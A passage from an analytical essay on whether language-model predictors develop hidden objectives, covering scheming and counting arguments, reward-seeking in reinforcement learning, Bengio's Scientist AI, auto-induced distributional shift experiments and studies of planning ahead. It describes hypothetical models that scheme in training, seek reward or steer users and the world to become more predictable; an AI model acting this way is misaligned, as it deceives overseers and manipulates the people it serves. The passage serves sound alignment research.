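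porby defends the terminology by pointing to reward shaping. Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward only when it has moved 100 metres. It may never get that far by chance, so its designers add a small reward for moving forwards. They could go on to reward particular ways of walking, and eventually specify the right output for every input. Reinforcement learning with that reward could adjust the network in much the same way as training on log loss does. On this view, a sparse reward and a predictor's loss are two ends of one scale.

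The scale justifies comparing the two, but it answers only part of the objection. A loss compares an output with the token that came next, while a goal of the kind porby worries about would concern what the output leads to. Calling both "utility functions" makes it easy to assume that tightly constraining the loss constrains the goal just as tightly.

### What the network can represent and compute

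When two goals fit the data equally well, one may still be easier for the network to acquire, because the network needs some way to recognise what a goal is about. Karvonen's chess model, for example, already contained an estimate of the players' skill, which a preference for strong play could have used. A preference about the players' ages would first have needed a way to infer age from their moves.

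This excludes many goals in a small chess model but few in a large language model, which has to represent almost everything people write about in order to predict their text. The model's own predictions may be an exception. porby points out in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* that a fixed collection of text contains no record of what the model in training will predict, so the model would have to infer what kind of predictor it is from descriptions of other predictors.

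A network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token. With 24 plausible choices at each step, a complete search of the next 20 tokens would cover about 4 × 10²⁷ continuations. porby asks whether designers could exclude some kinds of instrumental behaviour by choosing an architecture that does too little computation per token to support them.

The limit on computation is stronger evidence against explicit search than against a learned habit. A chess player can prefer a certain type of position without calculating how the game will end, and a network could favour a certain type of word in the same way. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can also spread a calculation over many tokens, although some of it then appears in their output.

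### Simplicity

People often expect training to favour simple goals, but simplicity can mean several things. Orseau and colleagues treat a goal as simple if it has a short description. For a neural network, a more relevant measure may be how many parameter settings produce roughly the same behaviour.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a measure of this kind called the local learning coefficient. Roughly speaking, it is low when a large region of parameter settings performs almost as well as the best one nearby. The theory comes from supervised learning, where the preferred solution after n examples is the one with the lowest value of

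nL + λ ln n.

L is the solution's average loss, and λ is its learning coefficient. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and a complex one a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 20. After 500 examples, their totals are about 81 and 134, so the simple solution is favored because its total is lower. After 5,000, the totals are about 543 and 270, and the complex solution is favored instead.

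The 2026 paper extends the theory to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. The extended theory predicts that an agent will begin with simple policies that perform poorly and move to complex ones that perform well. This pattern appeared in a grid-world experiment, where regret fell in sudden steps and the learning coefficient rose at the same points.

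If the same trade-off applies to predictors, a hidden goal that never affects the outputs in training is at a disadvantage. It can't lower the loss, so any extra complexity counts against it. The exception would be a goal that makes the rest of the network simpler, as wanting to win might do for an agent that plays Go. A predictor would gain less from this because it also has to predict the players who lose. But the theory describes an idealised learner, and the experiment studied simple policies in a small environment, not hidden goals in a language model.

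### The path of training

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small changes to its parameters. It may never reach a solution that fits the data equally well if the steps towards it would make the predictions worse. porby argues in *instrumentality makes agents agenty* that this has so far kept predictors from reaching solutions with more conventional goals. All the pure predictors that porby knew of had settled into solutions with very little instrumental behaviour. porby takes this as evidence that the two kinds of solution are in separate regions of the parameter space, and that gradient descent can't easily cross from one to the other.

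That evidence depends on existing predictors having no hidden objectives, which the proposed tests are supposed to check. It also comes only from models people have already trained, and a larger model or a different architecture might develop differently. Random initialisation can affect how a model generalises, and porby leaves open whether it could lead one model to seek a goal when another trained on the same data does not. If it could, we would learn less about other models from testing one.

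The path also depends on how a network stores its goals. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness from messy goal-directedness. A clean model stores its goal separately from its general machinery for pursuing goals, so training could redirect the machinery by changing only the goal. In a messy model, the apparent goal is the combined effect of many habits and impulses, so giving it a new goal would mean changing much of the network.

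People can plan for unfamiliar tasks, but they also act on habit, as when they grab a biscuit because they are walking past the jar. Carlsmith argues that varied environments favour explicit planning, while the need to act quickly in familiar ones favours habits. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, even if those instincts would fail with cryptocurrencies. Predicting text involves many subjects but allows limited computation per token, so these considerations don't show whether training produces a model that plans explicitly or one that relies on habits.

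### Counting hidden goals

*Scheming AIs* also gives a counting argument for one kind of hidden goal. A schemer is a model that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. It could have almost any long-term goal, since performing well in training would serve nearly all of them, whereas a model that cares about the training task itself needs a fairly specific goal. Far more of the goals that lead to high performance therefore belong to schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one, other things being equal. *Scheming AIs* treats this as a reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't use it to calculate a probability.

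Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns to sort 900 images into two classes and then has to sort 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new images, and every one is compatible with perfect performance on the first 900. Fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of them get at least 90 images right. Counting labellings would lead us to expect results no better than guessing, but real networks often do far better.

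Belrose and Pope object to assuming that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to prefer one, because the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They also doubt that a trained network has a separate place where training could put almost any goal.

Their reply defeats a simple count of goals, including the even draw in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, but it doesn't rule out counting the parameter settings that implement each solution, which is closer to what the learning coefficient measures. Solutions that generalise may well occupy much more of the parameter space than ones that don't, which would explain why networks generalise. Reviving the argument for schemers would require showing that they also occupy a large share of that space. Nobody has shown this for a large language model, so the number of possible long-term goals is, by itself,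 little evidence that training produces schemers.

The counting argument also assumes that schemers would do as well in training as other models. Carlsmith questions this with the example of two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Bob will probably be worse at the job because his compassion gets in the way. If a network's goals and abilities are similarly mixed together, a schemer might predict less accurately than a model with no ulterior goal. Training would then select against the schemer, although some spies perform very well in jobs they took for ulterior reasons.

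Carlsmith notes that scheming may require more goal-directedness than the training task does. A program can play the video game StarCraft well without planning for what happens after training. Similarly, a predictor can continue a story accurately without planning anything beyond it, so anyone who proposes that a predictor is scheming has to explain where the extra planning came from.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

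Reinforcement learning gives more reason to expect planning of this sort. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

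An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests how this could happen. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that, and those where it just does the task. Training makes the more successful approach more common, and the model gets better at whichever approach it practises.

Suppose that reasoning about the grader succeeds 60% of the time and the direct approach 50%, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the model reasoning about the grader by 60/50, or 1.2. If the model starts by doing so in one attempt out of 1,000, it takes about 38 rounds to do so half the time. With only one task, the direct approach gets almost all the practice, and its success rate may catch up before then. If the 38 rounds are spread over ten tasks, and reasoning about the grader carries over between tasks but the direct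 skills don't, then reasoning about the grader benefits from all 38 rounds while each direct skill gets only about four rounds of practice.

In the full toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to win. The boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line on a log-log graph. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, that it carries over at least as well as the direct skills do, and that getting better at a task directly doesn't help when the trained model reasons about the grader. These are strong assumptions, and the post calls the last one unrealistic.

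One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in training tasks therefore favours general abilities as well as general motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that training could favour about equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Some training techniques may also help the motivations developers intend to instil compete with these.

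All this work concerns reinforcement learning. A model that learns only to predict doesn't try out strategies on its training texts, so the results apply much more directly to assistants than to the base models they are built from.

The base model still affects the outcome, because it determines how common each trait is when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early advantage tends to grow. In the example above, a model that started out reasoning about the grader in one attempt out of ten would do so in half its attempts after about 12 rounds instead of 38. A tendency that is harmless in a base model could become important in the assistant built on it.

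## The case for and against prediction as the hidden objective

porby's leading candidate rests on a conditional claim. If a predictor has any goal beyond its current output, then better future prediction is among the likeliest. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* calls it "one of the most obvious ones" to look for, but porby doesn't expect existing predictors to have it. Someone could consistently put the chance of any hidden goal at 1% and give prediction 40% of that 1%. Prediction would then be both the best candidate to test and very unlikely to be there. So an argument that predictors have no goals at all can succeed without changing which goal a tester should look for first.

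### How far ahead the goal reaches

"Accurate prediction" can refer to four different goals, depending on which predictions count.

| Predictions that count | What a model could do to improve them |
|---|---|
| This output | Report honest probabilities |
| Later tokens in the same text | Favour words that lead to predictable passages |
| All later predictions by this model | Steer users towards easy questions, or try to stay in use |
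| Anyone's predictions | Make people and events more regular |

If a model's goal covers only its current output, and its prediction doesn't affect the outcome, the model has no reason to do anything but predict. With any of the wider goals, it can do better by giving up some accuracy now for more later. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that good strategies for the widest goal, maximising long-term accuracy, might include making the world more predictable.

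Suppose a model is writing a story and has reached a point where human authors quote a well-known song half the time and start a conversation the other half. The expected loss on the rest of the text is 20 nats after the song and 30 nats after the conversation. Giving the song a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.5 adds 0.83 nats of excess loss on this choice. But it also makes the song 45 percentage points more likely, which lowers the expected loss on the rest of the text by 4.5 nats. The model would therefore raise the song's probability if it were minimizing loss over the whole text, but not if it were minimizing loss on only the current output.

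Ordinary training can't distinguish these two models. The training text is fixed, so the model's probabilities don't affect the next word. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and changing one output changes only one term. Honest probabilities are therefore best for both goals on every training text. The two models behave differently only when their outputs affect what they later have to predict, as happens when a model's own output becomes part of its input.

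### The argument for a prediction objective

porby doesn't set out a full argument for the ranking, but the case for it looks like this:

1. Training keeps whatever makes a model's predictions more accurate.
2. A goal of accurate prediction fits all the training data by construction.
3. A large model needs concepts of prediction, accuracy and language models anyway, because people write about them.
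4. When a model predicts itself, or people whom it influences, log loss doesn't settle what it should output, so a goal could operate there at no cost in accuracy.
5. Therefore, if a predictor acquires a goal beyond its current output, better future prediction is among the likeliest.

### What training selects for

The claim that training selects for accuracy supports only the narrowest goal, because training grades each output immediately and gives it no credit for making later ones easier. A language model receives its input and answers directly. porby contrasts this with an imaginary model that has to cross a physical environment, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it can output a prediction. If training penalised that model for failing to predict, the model would have to learn to work towards making predictions, and might keep doing so outside training.

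Developers could still select for the wider goals by accident. If they saved several versions of a model and kept the one with the lowest error after deployment, they would favour a version that made its users easier to predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) forbids this selection method for that reason. Training a model on text that it helped to produce could have a similar effect. To test this, porby suggests comparing small predictors trained mostly on such text with ones trained on a fixed collection.

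Even if training did reward long-range accuracy, the model might not adopt it as a goal. Alex Turner argues that in reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which are usually about the task rather than the reward. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has been attending to the rubbish, so training strengthens its habits of finding and lifting rubbish. Turner adds that selecting for a score also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. For example, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mainly want other things.

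Researchers disagree about how far Turner's argument extends. The LessWrong forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, some algorithms choose actions by estimating the reward that will follow. In next-token training, by contrast, a language model never receives its loss as an input, because the loss only adjusts the parameters afterwards.

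Turner has since conceded that language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training could therefore strengthen thoughts about it. That concession matters less for a pure predictor, whose training begins with random parameters. At first the network has no concept of log loss that training could strengthen, and by the time it develops one, it already predicts well by other means.

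### Fit, concepts and cost

The goal's fit with all the training data is weak evidence for it, because a wish for White to win next year's chess games also fits. All four prediction goals fit too, so fit gives no reason to expect a wider one instead of the narrowest.

The point about concepts is stronger, at least for large models. A model trained on text about machine learning has much of what it would need to represent its own accuracy. But to act on a wider goal, it would also have to estimate how each word affects later predictions and adjust its probabilities accordingly. Neither step lowers the training loss, so the need for them counts against a wider goal, as it would against any hidden goal.

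Researchers could test whether a model has these parts by first looking in its activations for an estimate of how predictable the coming text will be. Finding one would not be enough, since an honest predictor might use it to tell a legal contract from a chat. Researchers would also need to alter the estimate and see whether the model's probabilities move away from the true frequencies and towards words that lead to more predictable text.

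### Predictions about the model itself

Suppose a model has to predict whether the next word it writes will be "yes", and then draws that word from its own prediction. Any probability it gives "yes", whether 0.9 or 0.2, is then correct, so log loss can't push the model towards a particular one. porby worries that the same freedom appears in a weaker form whenever a prediction influences the people it is about. Some of the available predictions may also score better than others, which would matter to a model whose objective was accurate prediction.

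This freedom lets a goal operate but doesn't create one. Habits carried over from similar texts, noise, or a goal unrelated to prediction could determine the answer instead. porby leaves open whether there is a "natural attractor" for a model's behaviour in these cases, and whether the lack of goal-seeking elsewhere would extend to them. Two of porby's suggested experiments address this. One is to try to make a toy predictor seek a goal when it predicts itself, even in a contrived setting. The other is to train a model on a huge number of self-referential predictions that all settle on a simple, harmless answer, then check whether it does the same in new cases.

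### Whether a predictor would become more goal-directed

A common worry about advanced AI is that a capable system will notice conflicts among its own tendencies and resolve them by pursuing some goal more consistently. A loose tendency to predict might then become a drive to secure accurate predictions. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argues that an ideal predictor would have no conflicts to resolve, because every output already satisfies its utility function. It would have no preferences that someone could exploit, and no change to itself would serve its utility function better.

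The argument shows that a predictor without further goals would be stable, but it does not show that training produces one. In some cases, log loss also does not specify a real model's output, and porby asks whether the rest of the model's training would determine how it became consistent in those cases.

### Other candidates

The claim about prediction is comparative, so other candidates have to face the same tests.

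| Candidate | What training rewards | What the model would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Better future prediction | Accuracy now, but not help for later outputs | An estimate of its effect on later predictions |
| Goals copied from people | Showing each goal where the text calls for it | Very little |
| An arbitrary long-range goal, pursued by behaving well in training | The good behaviour, whatever the goal behind it | Long-range planning and knowledge of its own training |
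| Pleasing a grader | High grades, once reinforcement learning begins | A model of what the grader likes |

Bengio and colleagues think that imitating human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Copying goals takes little extra machinery, because a model already has to represent what people want in order to predict them. But the people in the data want conflicting things. When predicting chess games, a model that always favoured White would mispredict Black's moves, so training rewards it for switching goals as the text changes. A base model is therefore likely to express copied goals in its text, but less likely to have one as a fixed preference. Further training that makes the model play a single character could remove this switching.

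Goals expressed in the text a model predicts can still be dangerous. A reader of porby's post imagined using a predictor to make real-world plans by having it imitate a committee of ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed. porby agreed that this could cause harm even if the model had no goals of its own.

There may be many arbitrary long-range goals, but each one is unlikely, so a tester has nothing specific to look for. These goals also require the most from the model, including the ability to hide the goal early in training.

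A base model's only grader is log loss, so pleasing the grader and predicting the next token are the same goal for it. In an assistant, the two goals differ. Reinforcement learning often grades a whole response, so it rewards early words for what they lead to. Pleasing the grader is therefore a better-supported candidate than future prediction for an assistant's hidden objective, and experiments can look for it directly.

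For a base model, porby's candidate is more plausible than the alternatives, but only in the form that covers later tokens in the same text. A fixed preference copied from people would reduce accuracy on the training data, and a long-range goal would need far more machinery. The words a model writes affect its later predictions whether or not it has a goal, so this objective would need only a slight tendency to favour text that is easy to predict. An objective of making all its future predictions accurate is less plausible, because the model would also have to represent itself as something that people will use again.

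### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes a new kind of predictor, called Scientist AI, designed to rule out a hidden goal. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect to explain a fixed set of observations. Its inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by averaging over those theories. The system treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one possible cause of it, so it can learn from what people write without imitating them.

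The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, which are ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have few affordances and no goals. The paper gives several reasons to expect that goals won't emerge:

- Training adjusts only the network's parameters to fit fixed data, so a prediction can't improve its score by changing the world.
- Every consistent question has one correct probability, so shifting the answer to serve a goal would be an error.
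- The system keeps no memory between questions in which to store a goal or track its situation.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable in advance. Planning for that agenda would also take computation away from accurate prediction.

The argument from fixed data applies equally to ordinary language models. The other arguments are weaker. A goal could persist in the network's parameters, which stay the same from one question to the next. The penalty on long descriptions applies to the theories, not directly to whatever process the network uses to evaluate them. If a question assumes something with zero probability, the correct answer is zero divided by zero, so any output satisfies the training objective. The paper therefore proposes screening out contradictory questions. To prevent self-fulfilling answers, users could also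 ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

raymond d, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its top-rated move as its move. The same comment points out that several world models might fit the data and give different but consistent answers, which would leave the system some freedom to choose. An ideal Scientist AI would average over all of them. However, the paper concedes that a network with limited computing power may miss some good theories entirely.

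A reply in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent when the score depends on outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, and when the system interacts more closely with the world. On this scale, training a system to raise a company's share price over several years would be near the top, reinforcement learning for today's language models is some way below it, and training that scores only the output is at the bottom. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, also treat agency as a matter of degree and speak of limiting goal-directedness. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* calls the plan unworkable and suggests that enough intelligence can bring goals and affordances with it.

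Another objection is that companies want agents, not predictors. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a predictor without goals could improve the monitors that companies already use to watch their agents.

### The 2026 safety argument

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper turns the proposal into a mathematical argument. Its central requirement is that training must never favour a predictor because of what its predictions bring about. Developers would also add a filter that withholds any answer the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would still raise that risk above a set limit. The main theorem is

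chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into groups with similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. After training, dangerous predictors make up at most C × R of each group. Their overall share is an average over the groups, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

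Almost everything therefore depends on C and R, but the paper calculates neither for a real network. It argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training points towards those errors. R is especially hard to estimate for accurate predictors, since a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well. As a test relevant to C, the paper suggests checking whether information available during training, such as gradients, reveals which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous. It gives requirements for sorting facts from claims in the training data, but no finished algorithm.

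Even a predictor that gives true answers throughout training may not be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports what the system itself considers most probable. It warns that rewarding true answers may still produce an agent that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. Scientist AI would have to state the claims its reasoning relies on and give each one a probability, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

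In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and its chance of going up equals the predicted probability, provided that the prediction is between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper formalises indifference to consequences as a kind of symmetry. Here, the symmetry requires the chance of going up from 3 to equal the chance of going down from −3. A predictor that obeys this rule can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, although the paper notes that it could steer the number towards zero.

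The predictor could also give a probability of 0.75 to whichever direction leads away from zero. The expected loss would then be 0.56 nats on every step from a nonzero number, compared with 0.69 nats for a fair coin. This would make the world easier to predict without favouring high or low numbers. The mirror symmetry alone does not rule out such a predictor, but the other symmetries in the full definition may.

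## Whether training teaches a model to help its later predictions

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument requires that training never favour a predictor because of the effects of its predictions. Training on a fixed archive of text meets this requirement. When predictions affect later data, small experiments show that whether training meets it depends on the learning algorithm. Even with fixed text, training shapes a model's computation at one token to help it predict later tokens, though this doesn't have to bias its outputs.

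### A deliberately wrong guess

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues built small "unit tests" to find out which learning algorithms come to exploit such changes.

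In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so guessing zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in any single round. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number will be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected total error of 2 per round. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error there but has no error on the second, so its expected total is about 1.25.

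Plain gradient descent passed the test. After each round, it moves each guess towards the number that came up, and those numbers average zero whatever the learner guessed before. The gradient measures only how the current error depends on the current guess, so it leaves out how a wrong guess makes the next round easier. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive like this hidden, because the wrong guess would improve performance but the learner wouldn't learn to make it even with unlimited capacity and training.

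They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often ended up guessing above 0.5, even though the measure of success had not changed. Some learners guess above 0.5 by chance, which lowers their error in the next round. Selection depends only on the errors, so these learners are copied regardless of why they succeeded. Larger populations make such learners more common, and shorter intervals create more opportunities to copy them.

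### Two ways to reward the future by accident

A game based on the prisoner's dilemma helps to explain why selection has this effect. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to value only the current reward, so a myopic agent should defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way did defect, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

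One possible reason is that selection depends on results that earlier moves have influenced. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with an outer training loop that adjusted an agent's parameters to increase its total reward over the last T rounds. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, which fits the explanation.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's moves in successive rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is already benefiting from that earlier move at selection. They give the example of five cooperating agents, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and selection copies it. In the next round it earns −0.5, the lowest reward in the group, so selection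 replaces it rather than a cooperator.

A correlation between an agent's successive actions can have this effect without any selection. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it with no weight on future rewards, and in three of five runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that alternates between long spells of cooperating and defecting usually cooperates just after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects just after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. The two estimates can therefore be about equal, even though defecting gives a higher reward after either move.

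This result is more fragile than it appears from the five runs. In a larger set of 30 runs, ten agents mostly cooperated. Every run also began with the previous move set to cooperate and with the agent given an invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. However, some agents that learned to cooperate were still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

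### The recommender and the attempted remedy

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users returned more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the audience narrow more quickly towards a single type of user.

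The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. If real systems behave the same way, the absence of this effect in a weak model is little evidence about a strong one. But the simulation is crude, and its designers built in the influence on users. The results also held only when the audience began as a fairly even mixture and its composition changed faster than users' interests.

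One attempted remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of a deliberately wrong guess goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both unit tests, this swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, the Q-learning agents did not mostly cooperate in any run.

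Swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the recommender's audience. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the audience become increasingly different, so a learner that suits one may not suit the next.

For language models, the closest equivalent to population-based training is the selection method that Bengio and colleagues forbid, in which a developer keeps whichever version has the lowest error after deployment. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on archived text doesn't carry the same risk, because no version can change the archive to make it easier to predict.

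### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Within a single text, gradient descent adjusts earlier computation to help later predictions. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute a series of internal vectors called hidden states at each token. When the model processes a later token, it can read the earlier hidden states through a mechanism called attention. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* points out that the model might therefore store information at token 32 that is useful only at token 64. This can't happen in a simpler network that reads a passage and makes only one prediction.

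Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects of training. Imagine that the model uses its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ, at each position i, and let Lⱼ be the loss at position j. The training gradient is the sum of

∂Lⱼ / ∂θᵢ

over all pairs with j ≥ i. When j equals i, the term improves the prediction at the same position. When j is greater than i, it changes the computation at position i to improve a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first type and 2,016 of the second. Even so, when Wu and colleagues examined the training of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the same-position terms together were consistently larger than the later-position terms together.

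Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a model computes something at one token because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. The alternative is that whatever helps with the current prediction also happens to help later, which they call leaving breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they use myopic training, which removes the terms where j is greater than i. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states for the benefit of later tokens. The myopia gap is the difference

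lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of an ordinary model,

where both models have the same architecture. A large gap means that good predictions depend on pre-caching.

### Measuring the myopia gap

Wu and colleagues first designed a task where pre-caching should help. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a signal. Usually it only has to output x, but with probability p, the signal means it must output the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does better if it calculates one sine at each position and stores the result.

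The ordinary models learned to do this. When p was 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always outputting zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model also did much better when p was only 0.01, with a loss of 0.096 compared with 1.10. At that setting, about 90% of the stored sines are never needed, because the chance that none of the next ten signals calls for a sum is 0.99¹⁰.

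The gap was much smaller for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens.

| Version | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, but reading hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats. The myopic model got 1.93 nats (94%) of this benefit, so most of the useful information seems to be breadcrumbs, meaning information computed to predict the current token that also helps predict later ones. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the current token, but soon did worse.

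The third row shows roughly how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction. The model in that row can use the information the ordinary model stored but doesn't have to store anything for later, and its loss is 0.02 nats lower. An ordinary model can therefore have a little excess loss simply because it is preparing for later tokens.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with both ordinary and myopic training and found that the myopia gap grew with model size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started from models that already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching, and the true gaps could be larger.

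Arithmetic also depended more on pre-caching than prose did. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to the same length. With padding to ten digits, the ordinary model multiplied five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time and the myopic model 5% of the time. With padding to five digits, the myopic model was correct 39% of the time. The ordinary model apparently used the extra positions for calculation. Myopic training doesn't reward this, because the calculation doesn't help predict the next zero.

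Finding information about later tokens in a hidden state doesn't prove that pre-caching put it there. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a model that has learned to compute something where it is immediately useful may also compute it at other positions (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*).

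Rofin and colleagues trained a model on the board game Othello and studied how it learned to represent squares that didn't affect the next legal moves. Gradients from later predictions contributed, but the shared parameters seem to have contributed more. However, myopic models, which are trained without those gradients, failed completely on a small task that requires two steps of attention, so shared parameters can't always replace pre-caching.

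### Planning in larger models

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models gain more from preparing for later tokens, but don't show what they prepare. In more recent studies, researchers look for a representation of a particular future word and alter it to see what changes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count such a representation as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a representation that influences the future word, and predicts that planning will also affect the words in between.

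In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely noun is "accountant", so the correct next word is "an". The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a" in tests like this. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Removing its internal representation of the planned noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening the same kind of representation in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes.

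Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found little such planning in the Qwen-3 models. Changing the larger models' representation of the rhyme often changed the final word, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than those in the original line did.

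In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. In the larger models, they could often identify the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly used that information. When they replaced Gemma's hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, the model switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. In ordinary text, a decoder trained on the hidden states predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

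A model's own output may strengthen its planning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that when two models generated random samples, their hidden states predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones. These predictions improved as each model's context included more of its own output.

There is now causal evidence that models plan, although the planning usually covers only a few words and varies between models of similar size. The open models in these studies are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Planning increased with model size in several of the tests, so the leading models probably plan more.

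### Why stored information need not tilt the output

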